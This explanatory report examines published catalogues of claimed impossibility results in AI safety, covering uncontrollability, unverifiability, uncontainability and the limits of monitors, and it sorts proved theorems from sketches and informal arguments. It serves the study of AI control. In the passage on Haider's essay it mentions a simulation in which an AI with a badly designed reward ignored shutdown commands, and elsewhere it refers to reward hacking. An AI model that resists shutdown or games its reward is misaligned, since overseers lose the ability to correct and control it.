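# Catalogues of Claimed Impossibility Results in AI Safety and Their Logical Status

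## What an impossibility theorem says, and how claims of impossibility can be sorted

AI safety is research on keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Several authors in the field have compiled catalogues of things they consider impossible: verifying an advanced AI system, predicting its actions, explaining its decisions both accurately and intelligibly, writing down human values for it, and keeping it under control. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wrote or co-wrote much of this literature. Some readers conclude from the catalogues that humans cannot control a superintelligence, meaning an AI system that outperforms them at nearly all intellectual tasks. Others deny that this follows.

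The dispute is hard to settle partly because the claims in the catalogues ("entries" from here on) differ so much in kind. Some are mathematical theorems whose proofs nobody disputes. Others rest on examples, an analogy, or a word such as "comprehend" that the argument never defines. Because they are listed together under similar names (unverifiability, unpredictability, uncontrollability), they are easy to mistake for the same kind of claim.

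Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) defines an impossibility theorem as a demonstration that nobody can solve a particular problem "as described in the claim", or a set of problems "in general". Many overstatements of these theorems come from dropping one of those two qualifications.

### Two meanings of "impossible"

In *On Doing the Impossible*, an essay about persevering with hard problems in AI, Yudkowsky (2008) observes that people use "impossible" to mean either a "mathematical proof of impossibility conditional on specified axioms" or "I can't see any way to do that".

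His example of proof is gears. Because people understand gears, they can prove that no collection of them obeying known physics makes a perpetual motion machine. His example of the looser meaning comes from his own career. He had once dismissed a precise understanding of intelligence as impossible and ruled out working on it, but some years later he was working on it. He admits that he had only ever used the word in the "can't see any way" sense. That kind of impossibility depends on what the speaker knows, and it can lessen as the speaker learns more.

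In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) quotes both meanings and aims for proof, promising rigorous argument and, "where possible", mathematical proofs. That qualification is fair, but it means the paper mixes proofs with other kinds of argument. Yampolskiy also quotes an older passage in which Yudkowsky points out that calling friendly AI (roughly, AI that wants to do right by humans) theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible design of mind, which a single counterexample would refute.

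Claims of that breadth can still be true, and people have proved some of them. The standard case comes from the theory of computation.

### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish and others run for ever. The halting problem is to tell which: given any program and any input, will the program eventually stop? A yes-or-no question about a class of cases is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly for every case, and the halting problem is undecidable in this sense. The proof takes a few lines. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give it in its usual modern form:

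1. Suppose that somebody has a checker which, for any program and any input, always finishes and always answers correctly whether the program halts on that input.
2. Use the checker to build a new program, *q*. A program is only text, so one program can take another as its input. Given a program *p*, *q* asks the checker whether *p* would halt if it received its own text as input.
3. If the answer is yes, *q* goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, *q* stops at once.
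4. Now run *q* on its own text. If *q* halts, the checker must have answered yes, and then *q* loops for ever. If *q* does not halt, the checker must have answered no, and then *q* stops. Both cases are contradictory, so there is no such checker.

For each proposed checker, the proof constructs a program *q* on which that checker fails, but a different checker, or a patient person, may handle *q* without trouble. Undecidability is a property of classes of cases, so an argument that calls one particular machine in one particular situation undecidable is mistaken. For a single program on a single input, the right answer is either yes or no, so an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" will give it, though this doesn't help us find out which of the two is right.

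Hamkins and Nenu found that Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which most textbooks credit with proving the halting problem undecidable, does not contain the word "halt"; Turing designed his machines to run for ever. He proved other questions undecidable, including whether a program will ever print a given symbol, which is equivalent to the halting problem. The self-referential argument appears in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit. This history does not affect the theorem, but Turing's printing problem is closer to what a safety engineer wants to know, which is whether a system will ever do a particular thing rather than whether it will stop.

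### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Rice published a generalisation of the halting result. For any non-trivial property of what programs compute, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

In the theorem's statement, a property of what programs compute is one that depends only on which outputs go with which inputs, so two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. Being over a hundred lines long is not such a property, and a computer can easily check it. "Non-trivial" means that at least one program has the property and at least one lacks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* points out that the theorem covers practically important questions, such as whether a program always returns an output or whether it adds numbers correctly.

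The proof turns a checker for the property into a checker for halting. Take the property "returns 0 on every input" and suppose that some algorithm decides it. To find out whether a program *p* halts on an input *x*, write a new program *t* that first runs *p* on *x*, throws the result away, and then returns 0. If *p* halts on *x*, *t* returns 0 whatever its own input is. If *p* runs for ever, *t* never returns anything. So the supposed algorithm, on reading the text of *t*, would reveal whether *p* halts on *x*, and no algorithm can do that for every *p* and *x*. Other properties need only a small change: in place of "return 0", *t* runs some program that has the property in question. (This assumes that a program which never returns anything lacks the property. If it has it, the argument goes through for the opposite property instead.)

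Now consider a program that consists of one line:

`print("Hello")`

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it prints "Hello" and nothing else, whatever the input. Anyone can see that a program whose only instruction is to print "Hello" does this. The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but individual cases may still be easy. Yampolskiy accepts this point, writing that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe" because people can verify its source code.

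In *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?*, a blog post, the computer scientist Lipton (2009) observes that people write most real programs in such a way that one can often see that they halt. For instance, a program whose only loops have fixed bounds must halt. He also mentions Terminator, a Microsoft project that had good success in discovering whether a program could hang the operating system. He tentatively concludes that the halting problem is impossible in general but "perhaps not in most examples that we care about". Engineers can also work within this limit by building a checker that may answer "don't know", errs only on the side of caution, or accepts only programs in a restricted form that makes the proof easy.

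One of Lipton's readers, a mathematician who works on tilings, warned in the comments against relaxing too much. Whether a given set of shapes can tile the plane is also undecidable. The answer is obvious for most sets, but any proposed algorithm fails on some strange set, and the search for strange sets led to shapes that tile the plane only in non-repeating patterns. Such cases may matter, and people are likely to miss them if they dismiss everything undecidable as impractical. Whether trained AI systems resemble Lipton's well-behaved programs or the strange sets of tiles depends on the systems themselves and can't be determined from Rice's theorem.

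### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

The entries also include two results about proof. One is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which applies to any consistent formal system (a set of axioms and rules of inference that a machine can check) in which one can do a certain amount of elementary arithmetic. Every such system can express statements that it can neither prove nor disprove.

Löb's theorem applies to systems of the same sort with slightly more arithmetic. If such a system proves "if *A* has a proof in this system, then *A* is true" for some statement *A*, then it also proves *A* itself.

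Applied to every statement, Löb's theorem implies that a system that proved all its own proofs trustworthy would prove everything, including falsehoods. Brcic and Yampolskiy therefore state it informally as the claim that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives as background a question that Leon Henkin posed in 1952, inspired by Gödel's work.

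Gödel's theorem is about what one can derive in a particular system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* says that people often misunderstand it as showing that some truths can never be proved. A statement with no proof in one system has a proof in another, if only because somebody can add it as an axiom. This reply has limits, as the entry also explains. Some truths of arithmetic can't be proved even from the standard axioms of set theory, which are more than enough for all ordinary mathematics, and proving them would require methods that mathematicians today would not regard as unproblematic. However, Gödel's theorem does not apply to some useful theories. The elementary theory of the real numbers, with addition and multiplication, is complete and decidable, and so is elementary Euclidean geometry. If engineers can state a safety requirement wholly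 within one of these theories, incompleteness does not prevent them from settling it.

### Sorting the entries

All four theorems are beyond dispute, but none of them is about a real AI system. For every entry in the catalogues, it therefore helps to ask what kind of reasoning supports its core claim and what further assumption is needed to apply that claim to real AI systems. This way of sorting the entries is this report's own, although Brcic and Yampolskiy mark in their table which entries they consider proven.

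An entry's central claim may be a proved theorem, meaning that it follows from stated premises by a published proof. The theorem can be about purely mathematical objects, such as functions or rankings, or about a formal model of an AI system. A proof sketch has the form of a proof but leaves a key term undefined or a key step unproved. According to Brcic's web list, *Impossibility theorems in AI*, some proofs in the field start by defining a superintelligence as something strictly more intelligent than humans. Such an argument is a sketch if it never specifies what "more intelligent" measures.

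A conjecture is a definite claim that nobody has proved or refuted. The best-known one in computer science is P ≠ NP, roughly the claim that for some problems a computer can check a solution quickly but cannot find one quickly. An informal argument builds a case from obstacles, examples or analogy and offers no formal statement to prove. Lord Kelvin's supposed remark that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible would be an informal argument at best, and Lipton doubts that Kelvin ever made it. Most of what people know about engineering or politics comes from informal arguments, and some of those are very strong. But they are closer to Yudkowsky's "I can't see any way to do that" than to his proof from axioms, and, unlike a theorem, they can be overturned by a new idea.

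A bridging assumption connects a theorem about formal objects to real AI systems. It is usually unproved and often unstated. Lipton's post gives an example from another field, a paper from the early 1900s (he had lost the citation) that proved no chemical rocket could reach orbit. The physics was correct and the assumptions about chemical energy were reasonable. But the proof also rested on the unstated assumption that the rocket's mass stays constant, when a real rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel. Quantum cryptography provides a similar example. In 1984, Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard proposed a way to exchange secret keys, with a proof of security. The proof assumed that the light source emits one photon at a time, but real sources sometimes emit several, and an eavesdropper can exploit the extra ones.

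An argument of the same build circulates about AI. A trained neural network is a program that no human wrote; no algorithm decides the interesting properties of arbitrary programs; therefore nobody can ever prove a trained network safe. Here Rice's theorem is the core, and the bridging assumption has two parts: that the networks which come out of training are as varied as programs in general, and that a checker has to give a verdict on every one of them. Developers could drop the demand for a verdict and reject any network that their checker cannot handle. Whether any network worth having would then pass is an open question, and a serious one, but it is no longer a question about Rice's theorem. (The theorem on containing a superintelligence needs a bridge of much the same kind.)

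Some assumptions that connect a theorem to real systems are well supported. Real gears, for example, obey known physics closely enough that nobody should invest in a perpetual motion machine. The assumption still has to be stated and examined each time a theorem is applied.

Suppose a proof shows that no method in some class X solves problem Y. Lipton writes that in response "I should look carefully at methods that lie outside X", and that he should also check whether X really captures all the possible methods. Brcic reprints the passage in his web list as a warning to go with the theorems. Lipton's example is the trisection of the angle. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no construction with straightedge and compass can divide every angle into three equal parts, but it can be done with a ruler that has two marks on it. Lipton is troubled that people who write impossibility proofs are often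 careless about X and rely on anecdote or personal experience to show that it is complete.

This advice helps a critic of the catalogues only if the critic can name a method outside X that would solve Y, and people may disagree about what counts as solving Y. A reader commenting on the same post raised a famous 1985 theorem that computers in a network with no common timing cannot be sure of reaching agreement if even one of them may crash. Lipton replied that the result rests on assumptions that do not always hold, since one can allow randomness, or protocols that fail with very low probability. That is a good answer for most engineering, but Yampolskiy would not accept it for superintelligence. He holds that when humanity's survival is at risk, anything short of 100% safe AI is not safe enough, so a method that fails very rarely does not solve his problem. How much safety is enough is a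 judgement that cannot be derived from a theorem about programs.

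## The lists: who compiled them, what they contain and how they mark proof

### From a web page to a survey

The shortest catalogue is Brcic's web page, *Impossibility theorems in AI*, which reproduces a LinkedIn post of his and cites nothing later than 2020. Five of its seven entries cite Yampolskiy: unverifiability, unpredictability, unexplainability, incomprehensibility and uncontrollability. The other two are about human values. One gathers theorems on serving people whose interests conflict, of which Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting is the most famous. The other is Stuart Armstrong's result that an observer cannot infer people's preferences from their behaviour without further assumptions.

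Brcic presents all seven as things that somebody has shown to be impossible. He remarks that the proofs work by contradiction, some from a definition of superintelligence and others from self-reference, as in the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), but he does not say which entries use which. The entry on uncontrollability deserves particular caution because it gives the conclusion of an argument without the premises. Yampolskiy had defined the AI control problem as the question of how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. Brcic's entry uses the same wording to say that humanity cannot do this.

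The survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy is far longer. They posted it in September 2021, revised it in 2022 and published it in *ACM Computing Surveys*, in an issue dated 2024. They collected theorems that bear on AI and sorted them by mechanism, meaning the kind of obstacle that makes something impossible. The five mechanisms are deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs and intractability.

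A deductive result shows that assuming something is possible leads to a contradiction, as in the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. Indistinguishability means that two situations call for different actions but look the same to whoever has to act. For example, if two sealed boxes weigh the same and rattle the same, but one holds a bomb, nobody can tell which one by weighing and shaking them. Induction extends conclusions from observed cases to unobserved ones, but a finite number of observations never forces a single answer about the rest. In a trade-off, one can meet each of several demands separately but not all of them together. An intractable problem can be solved in principle, but the solution needs more time or memory than anyone will ever have.

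Sorting by mechanism is useful because it suggests possible ways around a result. Someone facing the two boxes can look for another instrument, such as an X-ray machine. People facing a trade-off can choose which demand to give up, and intractability often matters less if an approximate answer is acceptable. Deductive results seem the hardest to get around. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude from them that nobody can have a 100% guarantee of security, which implies little about how safe a system might in fact be. They also warn that some of the theorems do not apply widely because they are too specific or rest on unstated assumptions. This is the problem of bridging assumptions, which their table has no column for.

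### What the survey's table shows

The survey's main table has a column headed "Proven", with Y for yes, N for no and a tilde for a proof that is not rigorous. The column is needed because the mechanism does not show whether anyone has proved the claim, since an argument can rest on a widely recognised trade-off and still lack a proof.

The table has about 44 entries, counting each name once even where the table cites two sources for it. The compilers give about 31 of these (roughly 70%) a plain Y, for a full proof. They give five a tilde, for a proof they consider not rigorous, which corresponds roughly to a proof sketch. The other eight (nearly 20%) have an N, which means that the claim has no proof, not that somebody has refuted it. Some N entries may be precise conjectures and others loose arguments from examples, but the column does not separate these.

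The figure of 31 also includes results that are not independent of each other. The table lists uncontainability (nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence will stay within safe bounds) and unverifiability (nobody can establish for certain that an arbitrary program does what it should) separately, but both follow from Rice's theorem with little further work. Anyone who doubts that the theorem has much bearing on trained AI systems therefore has the same reason to doubt both entries. Even if the theorem is relevant, the two entries amount to one finding.

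Another entry in the table, "Free Lunch in continuous spaces", is a possibility result rather than an impossibility result. The "no free lunch" theorems of search and learning theory show, roughly, that no method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. The entry refers to the finding that this does not hold for problems with continuous quantities, where some methods can be better on average. This limits the reach of a well-known impossibility theorem, which is a good reason to mention it in a survey of the subject, but it should not be counted among the things that AI or its makers cannot do.

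Brcic and Yampolskiy label unexplainability inconsistently. In their prose, they call it impossible to give a fully accurate and comprehensible explanation of certain decisions, but in their table they mark the entry N, which is much less certain. The table is probably the better guide, since filling it in forced them to choose a mark.

The survey's table does not include two claims from Yampolskiy's other work. Unownability is the claim that nobody can fully own an advanced AI system, and unmonitorability is the claim that nobody can reliably watch an AI system and catch dangerous abilities in time. Neither has a mark, so readers have to judge them from the arguments alone.

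A Y in the column means that somebody has proved a theorem. The column's biggest limitation is that it doesn't show which bridging assumptions the theorem needs before it applies to a product a company is about to release.

### Lists that argue for a conclusion

Brcic and Yampolskiy set out to survey a field. In his paper on controllability, Yampolskiy instead collects impossibilities to support the claim that humans cannot fully control advanced AI.

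*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), the preprint of that paper, begins with the burden of proof. Yampolskiy writes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is not unsolvable before they invest in solving it, and that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that humans can control advanced AI. He looked for academic work on whether the control problem is solvable, found none, and turned to blog posts and forum comments. By his own account, neither those who think the problem is solvable nor those who doubt it had offered proofs. One of the optimists he quotes, Tobias Baumann, put the chance of successful alignment, in a narrow sense, at about 80% after allowing for the views of more pessimistic people. He also quotes Paul Christiano, who holds that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence of its difficulty unless they produce proofs of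 impossibility.

One item on the pessimistic side is labelled a theorem. In a 2016 paper that Yampolskiy quotes, Dustin Juliano offers two proofs that the "global" control problem, which is to stop every advanced AI anywhere from escaping human control, has no solution. In the first, somebody extracts the code of an AI program that others have proved safe, removes the safety features and spreads copies that nobody can recall. In the second, somebody independently builds and spreads an equally capable program with no safety features. Both scenarios are plausible and the worry behind them is serious, but they are proofs only if we assume that such a person will exist and that nobody will stop the copies from spreading. Those are assumptions about people and governments. The proofs also don't show that a single system must escape the control of its builders while they still hold it. Yampolskiy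 quotes the theorem in a section where he notes the "absence of proofs or rigor", so he does not seem to consider it a real theorem either.

His own approach is more systematic. He gathers more than thirty published definitions of the control problem and related terms before giving his own. He also distinguishes four kinds of control, ranging from explicit control, where a car told to stop does so in the middle of the highway, to delegated control, where the car decides where its passenger should go. He then restricts the paper to the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he reasons that a solution to it would also handle the easier cases.

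An impossibility proof for the hardest case does not carry over to easier cases, though a solution would. Even if nobody can control a self-improving superintelligence, people might still be able to control a less capable system, or one that does not modify its own code. Yampolskiy leaves those cases to future work, and adds that progress in technology will eventually force people to face the hardest one. His argument depends on that forecast, because otherwise people could respond to a proof about the hardest case by building only the easier systems.

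Yampolskiy's wording also varies in strength. In the preprint's abstract, which the journal version keeps almost unchanged, he promises arguments and supporting evidence "indicating" that humans cannot fully control advanced AI. In the preprint's introduction, he writes that he shows that the problem is unsolvable.

In 2024 Yampolskiy published a book that brings much of this work together. Five of its thirteen chapters deal with impossibilities: unpredictability, unexplainability together with incomprehensibility, unverifiability, unownability and uncontrollability. The rest cover topics such as accidents, machine consciousness and sceptics about AI risk. The chapter on uncontrollability is by far the longest, at about seventy pages. Its section called "Proving Uncontrollability" is about three pages long and is followed by about twenty-five pages of "evidence", first from thirteen fields,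 including control theory, economics and astronomy, and then from fifteen topics in AI safety. Unverifiability, which is supported by a theorem, is presented there in the same way as AI failures and reward hacking (when a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted).

Another chapter of the book offers a way round one of the entries on Brcic's web page. People's values conflict, and theorems like Arrow's limit how well any single scheme can serve everyone. Yampolskiy proposes giving each person a simulated universe, so that no single scheme has to serve everyone. This is the approach Lipton recommended for impossibility theorems, which is to look for a premise that one could give up, in this case that everybody must live in the same world.

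Sawsan Haider's essay *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, which cites work from as late as 2024, draws on Yampolskiy and makes a bolder claim about proof. Haider names five constraints on controlling AI: incompleteness, indeterminacy, incorrigibility, unverifiability and incomputability. According to the abstract, the theories behind them "collectively prove" that containment is impossible.

The support for the five is very uneven. For incomputability, Haider relies on a published theorem by Alfonseca and colleagues about a formal model of a superintelligence. For unverifiability, Haider applies Löb's theorem to an imagined AI that has to vouch for a more powerful successor. For incompleteness, Haider starts with Gödel and extends the argument to AI using the command "Disobey this order", which a machine can neither obey nor disobey without contradiction. Haider calls such commands "analogous"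 to Gödel's unprovable statements, which does not amount to applying the theorem. The case for indeterminacy is philosophical and combines David Hume's point that facts alone do not tell anyone what they ought to do with the view that no written code can capture morality. For incorrigibility, Haider's evidence includes a simulation in which a badly designed reward function led an AI system to ignore shutdown commands. That is a good reason to worry about reward functions, but one simulation cannot show that every design will fail.

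The five arguments together don't amount to a proof either. They might if they were steps in a single derivation, but Haider presents them as separate constraints. If one of them proves that containment is impossible, the other four are unnecessary. If none does, together they form a cumulative case, which may be persuasive without being a proof.

Haider defines complete control as the ability to predict everything an AI system does and to ensure that it meets the safety requirements in every possible scenario. Very few complicated machines of any kind meet that standard. Haider's advice is accordingly mild, and many people who reject the essay's title could accept it. The essay recommends that developers stop pursuing perfect containment and put their money into monitoring, human oversight and methods with a small but non-zero rate of error.

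Ellen (2023), in the forum post *The Control Problem*, starts from a definition in Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey, on which system A controls system B if A can influence B to reach A's desired states. Ellen then breaks control into a loop of five steps. To keep its own effects safe, an AI system must detect what is happening around it, model it, simulate what will happen next, compare the result with a standard, and correct its course. Ellen presents the limits on each step as questions, fifteen in all, such as how short the delay between measuring and correcting can be, and how far sensors in one place can pick up effects spread over many places.

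Questions are an honest form for material at this stage, and Ellen states that "No formal reasoning is included". But some of the questions give the name of a known result in brackets, and readers may take the name to imply more than the result shows. Ellen mentions the knapsack problem, for example, when asking how a machine would weigh different effects against each other. The problem is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Nobody knows a fast method that finds the best choice in every case, but some fast methods come close. The result would therefore constrain an AI system only if safety required the exact optimum, and Ellen does not argue that it does.

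Ellen ends the post with the much stronger claim that artificial general intelligence, meaning machinery that learns and maintains itself without people, "would necessarily converge on causing the extinction of all humans". Ellen credits the reasoning to Forrest Landry, who argues that such machinery would tend over time to reshape its surroundings to suit its own parts. Making computer chips, for instance, takes temperatures above 1400 °C, while people can only live near room temperature. One reader replied that the machines would have the rest of the solar system to work with, and that Ellen had described a plausible scenario rather than a logical necessity. The reader has a point, since a claim that something must happen needs a derivation and Ellen didn't include one.

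### Limits tied to a method or a setting

Other authors make narrower claims, which makes it easier to see what would count against them. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) examined a method of training AI systems in which people compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Casper and colleagues sort the problems with this method into tractable ones, which developers could solve while still using it, and fundamental ones, which they could fully solve only by moving to another method or adding something to this one.

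Calling a problem "fundamental" in this sense is a judgement about what one specified family of methods can do, not a claim that the problem is impossible to solve. Because the family is specified, a critic who wants to get past the problem knows where to start. Most entries in the other lists do not provide such a starting point.

Some later work supports classing certain problems as fundamental. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites Casper and colleagues for the point that finite feedback does not guarantee that a model learns the intended objective or that its good behaviour will last in new conditions. Großmann also cites a 2026 result by Gopalan and colleagues on direct preference optimisation, a newer method that learns from people's comparisons without a separate model to predict them. This method can also go wrong when its built-in assumptions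 do not match people's real preferences, so dropping the separate model does not by itself remove the difficulty of capturing what people want. This evidence concerns only particular problems, and a proper check of the sorting would also have to count how many of the tractable problems developers have since solved.

Großmann's own paper makes three claims about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values. The first is that alignment has no clear definition, because people disagree about values and change their minds. The second is that nobody can solve the problem even under a fixed definition. The third is that solving it would still not keep society safe, because well-behaved systems can do harm together. Only the second is an impossibility claim of the sort found in the other catalogues, and it is worded more cautiously in the text than in the title.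 Großmann accepts that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, but denies that there can be a general guarantee for systems in open-ended use.

In supporting the second claim, Großmann mostly makes clear which parts are theorems. On verification, Großmann presents mathematical results about how hard it is to check programs and neural networks, then notes that they concern the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to check. On monitoring, Großmann presents theorems first, then experiments described as "empirical work". The experiments show how present monitors fail but cannot show that every future monitor will, so the general claim depends on the theorems and on how well they fit real systems.

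Großmann also answers the objection that near-perfect alignment would be good enough. Yampolskiy replied that a single failure might be fatal. Großmann's main reply is that rare failures add up when a system is used heavily. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it ten million times a day, it will fail about ten times a day. This is simple arithmetic and needs no theorem, though how much it matters depends on how bad each failure is. Großmann also considers a proposal to combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier to obtain probabilistic guarantees, and responds that such a guarantee is only as good as the model of the world. This response identifies the assumption on which the proposal depends but does not refute it.

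Guo (2026) lists sixteen "impossibility specifications" for engineers in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, and claims a proof for each. Each specification consists of a computable boundary, the penalty for crossing it, and a rule for designing systems that stay within it. The central one is a limit on how long a chain of reasoning a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, can carry out reliably. According to Guo, the number and width of the network's layers determine this limit, training cannot change it, and it fell between 19 and 31 in twelve architectures.

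Guo also reports that systems that hand part of the work to outside tools do better than models that reason alone, at about a third of the cost per task. The impossibility result applies to a network working alone, so the design rule is to give the network outside tools. Guo is also unusually open about what remains unproved. The thesis divides its subject into four domains, which form six pairs. Guo proves a combined result for one pair, describes the obstacles that blocked another, and lists the other four as open.

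### Which compilers mark what is proved?

The lists can all be compared on whether a reader can tell from them which claims have a proof. Their purposes differ too much for a comparison of length or quality to mean much.

| List | Size | How the compiler marks proof |
|---|---|---|
| *Impossibility theorems in AI* | 7 entries | One remark about proof for the whole list |
| Brcic and Yampolskiy | About 44 entries | A mark for every entry: yes, no or not rigorous |
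| Yampolskiy's 2024 book, chapter on uncontrollability | 13 fields and 15 safety topics | A separate section for the proof; everything else is "evidence" |
| Haider | 5 constraints | No marks; claims that they amount to a proof together |
| Ellen | 15 questions in 5 groups | A statement that the post contains no formal reasoning |
| Casper and colleagues | Problems of one training method | Sorts by whether the method can be repaired, not by proof |
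| Großmann | 3 claims | Mostly separates theorems from experiments in the prose |
| Guo | 16 specifications | Claims a proof for all; marks which combinations are open |

Only Brcic and Yampolskiy both mark each entry separately and include entries without a proof. This makes their table, despite its oddities, the best place to look up a claim quoted from one of the other lists.

Looking up a result by name is risky, however, because the same name can mean different things in different lists. In the survey, uncontainability is a consequence of Rice's theorem. Haider's "containment" covers complete control in all possible scenarios. Ellen uses "uncontainability" for the claim that nobody can give a sound statistical guarantee that the risk of human extinction from AI will stay below some chosen level. In a footnote, Ellen reports that Yampolskiy had used the word for the impossibility of confining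 an AI system's actions to a box, and concedes that the new meaning could confuse people. A Y in the survey's table does not support Ellen's claim, because Rice's theorem is not about probabilities.

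## Unobservability and other theorems taken from control theory and learning theory

The first row of Brcic and Yampolskiy's table lists "unobservability" with an unqualified Y under "proven". The theorem behind it comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, and gives a test for observability that some systems pass and others fail. It does not prove that AI systems in general are unobservable, though readers of the table may suppose it does. The table has several more entries from control theory and learning theory. Most of the proofs are sound, but short summaries of them tend to leave out a premise.

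### The test for observability

Brcic and Yampolskiy define observability as the ability to infer the state of a black box from its inputs and outputs. In the simplest case the state *x* is a list of *n* numbers that changes step by step according to a fixed rule, and a sensor gives a reading *y* that depends on the state:

`x(t+1) = A x(t)`

`y(t) = C x(t)`

Here *A* is a matrix (a square table of numbers) that turns the present state into the next one, and *C* gives the weight that each component of the state has in the reading. The system is observable if no two starting states produce the same series of readings. Anyone who knows *A* and *C* can then work out the starting state from the readings, and every later state from that.

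The test for this is to stack the rows *C*, *CA*, *CA*² and so on up to *CA*ⁿ⁻¹ in a matrix. The system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank *n*, which means that it has *n* rows none of which is a combination of the others. Readings after the first *n* never help, because *A*ⁿ is a combination of lower powers of *A*.

For example, a system might have a state with two components and a matrix *A* with 0.9 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. At each step the first component shrinks to 90% of its value and the second to half, and neither affects the other. If the sensor reads only the first component, then *C* = (1, 0). The rows *C* and *CA* are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0), so the rank is 1 and the system fails the test. The readings would be the same whether the second component was 4 or 4 million.

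If the sensor instead reads the sum of the two, then *C* = (1, 1). The rows are (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.5), the rank is 2, and the system passes. If the first two readings are 10 and 7.4, the starting state must have been 6 and 4. The sensor gives only one number at a time, but two readings are enough to separate the components because they fade at different speeds. If both faded to 90% of their value at each step, the second reading would always be 90% of the first and would add no information.

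The test assumes perfect sensors and a known, linear rule, so a system can pass it even when its state is hard to estimate in practice. With fading rates of 0.9 and 0.89, for example, the system is observable, but an error of 0.01 in the second reading changes the estimate of the first component by 1.

### Controllable but not observable

Brcic and Yampolskiy correctly write that uncontrollability of the state is the dual of unobservability, but they incorrectly infer that "state controllability is impossible without observability".

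The same two-component system is a counterexample. If an operator can choose an input *u* at each step, the rule becomes `x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)`. A system is controllable if, for any two states, some series of inputs takes it from the first to the second. The test is the same as before, except that the columns *B*, *AB* and so on go side by side. If *B* = (1, 1), the input pushes both components equally. The columns are then (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.5), the rank is 2, and the system is controllable. If the sensor reads only the first component, the system is also unobservable.

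Duality relates two different systems. The pair (*A*, *C*) is observable exactly when the pair (*A*ᵀ, *C*ᵀ) is controllable, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Each sensor in the first system becomes an input in the second. So the failure of the sensor (1, 0) implies that an *input* of (1, 0) would fail to control the second system, and it would never reach that system's second component. The sensor's failure implies nothing about an input of (1, 1).

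The survey's sentence resembles a true claim, which probably explains the mistake. Feedback control of an unknown state needs an estimate of whatever matters to the goal. Controllability guarantees that the right inputs exist, but the operator has to know the state to choose them. Suppose the operator wants to bring both components to zero in two steps. From a start of 6 and 4, the right inputs are −9.65 and then 3.825. From 6 and 0, they are −12.15 and then 6.075. The sensor shows 6 in both cases, and the later readings will also agree as long as the operator applies the same inputs. An operator who assumes the second start when the first is correct will leave the hidden component at 1.

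How much this matters depends on how the hidden component changes when left alone. In the example it halves at every step, so the operator's error soon becomes negligible. If it grew by 10% at every step, two starting states with identical sensor readings would drift further apart, and no rule based on those readings could keep both near zero.

### When the system is a neural network

Applying unobservability to an AI system requires assuming that its internal state is hidden from the people who want to control it. This assumption is false for a neural network running on its developer's own computers. The network consists of weights, which are numbers fixed in training, and activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input. The developer can record all of them. In the notation above, every component of the state has its own sensor, and the system is therefore observable.

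Even with a complete record of the activations behind an answer, nobody can easily tell whether the network was trying to be helpful or only to appear so. This difficulty of interpreting activations is serious, perhaps the central one for anyone who hopes to oversee advanced AI by looking inside it. The observability theorem doesn't address it, because the theorem treats a state as known once somebody has the list of numbers.

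The assumption is more reasonable for outsiders. A customer or regulator who can only send questions and read answers faces a black box, and two networks that differ internally may have given the same answers to every question so far. Even the developer's record covers only the network. If a system acts on the internet, its surroundings include other computers and people whose states nobody records. But these are limits on particular observers' access, and laws or contracts can sometimes change them. Whether a given observer has enough access has to be checked case by case.

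### Must a good controller contain a model?

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves a much weaker result than its title states. The theorem seems to support the claim that people need a model of an AI system in order to control it. If that claim is true, and nobody has a good model of an advanced system, then control looks hopeless.

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system takes one of several states *S* with fixed probabilities. A regulator responds with an action *R*, and the state and action together determine an outcome *Z*. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of *Z* as small as possible. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is zero when the outcome is certain and one bit when there are two equally likely outcomes. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state with the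 same action.

The proof first shows that an optimal regulator produces a single outcome for each state. If the regulator sometimes produced one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall would make the distribution more lopsided and lower the entropy, so the regulator wouldn't be optimal. An optimal regulator might still choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome, but removing this randomness doesn't change the outcome, and it leaves a function from states to actions.

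Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, gives an example with three equally likely states. A regulator that tosses a coin in one of the states gets the most common outcome five times in six, so the entropy of the outcome is about 0.65 bits. If it always picks the better action instead, the outcome is certain and the entropy falls to zero.

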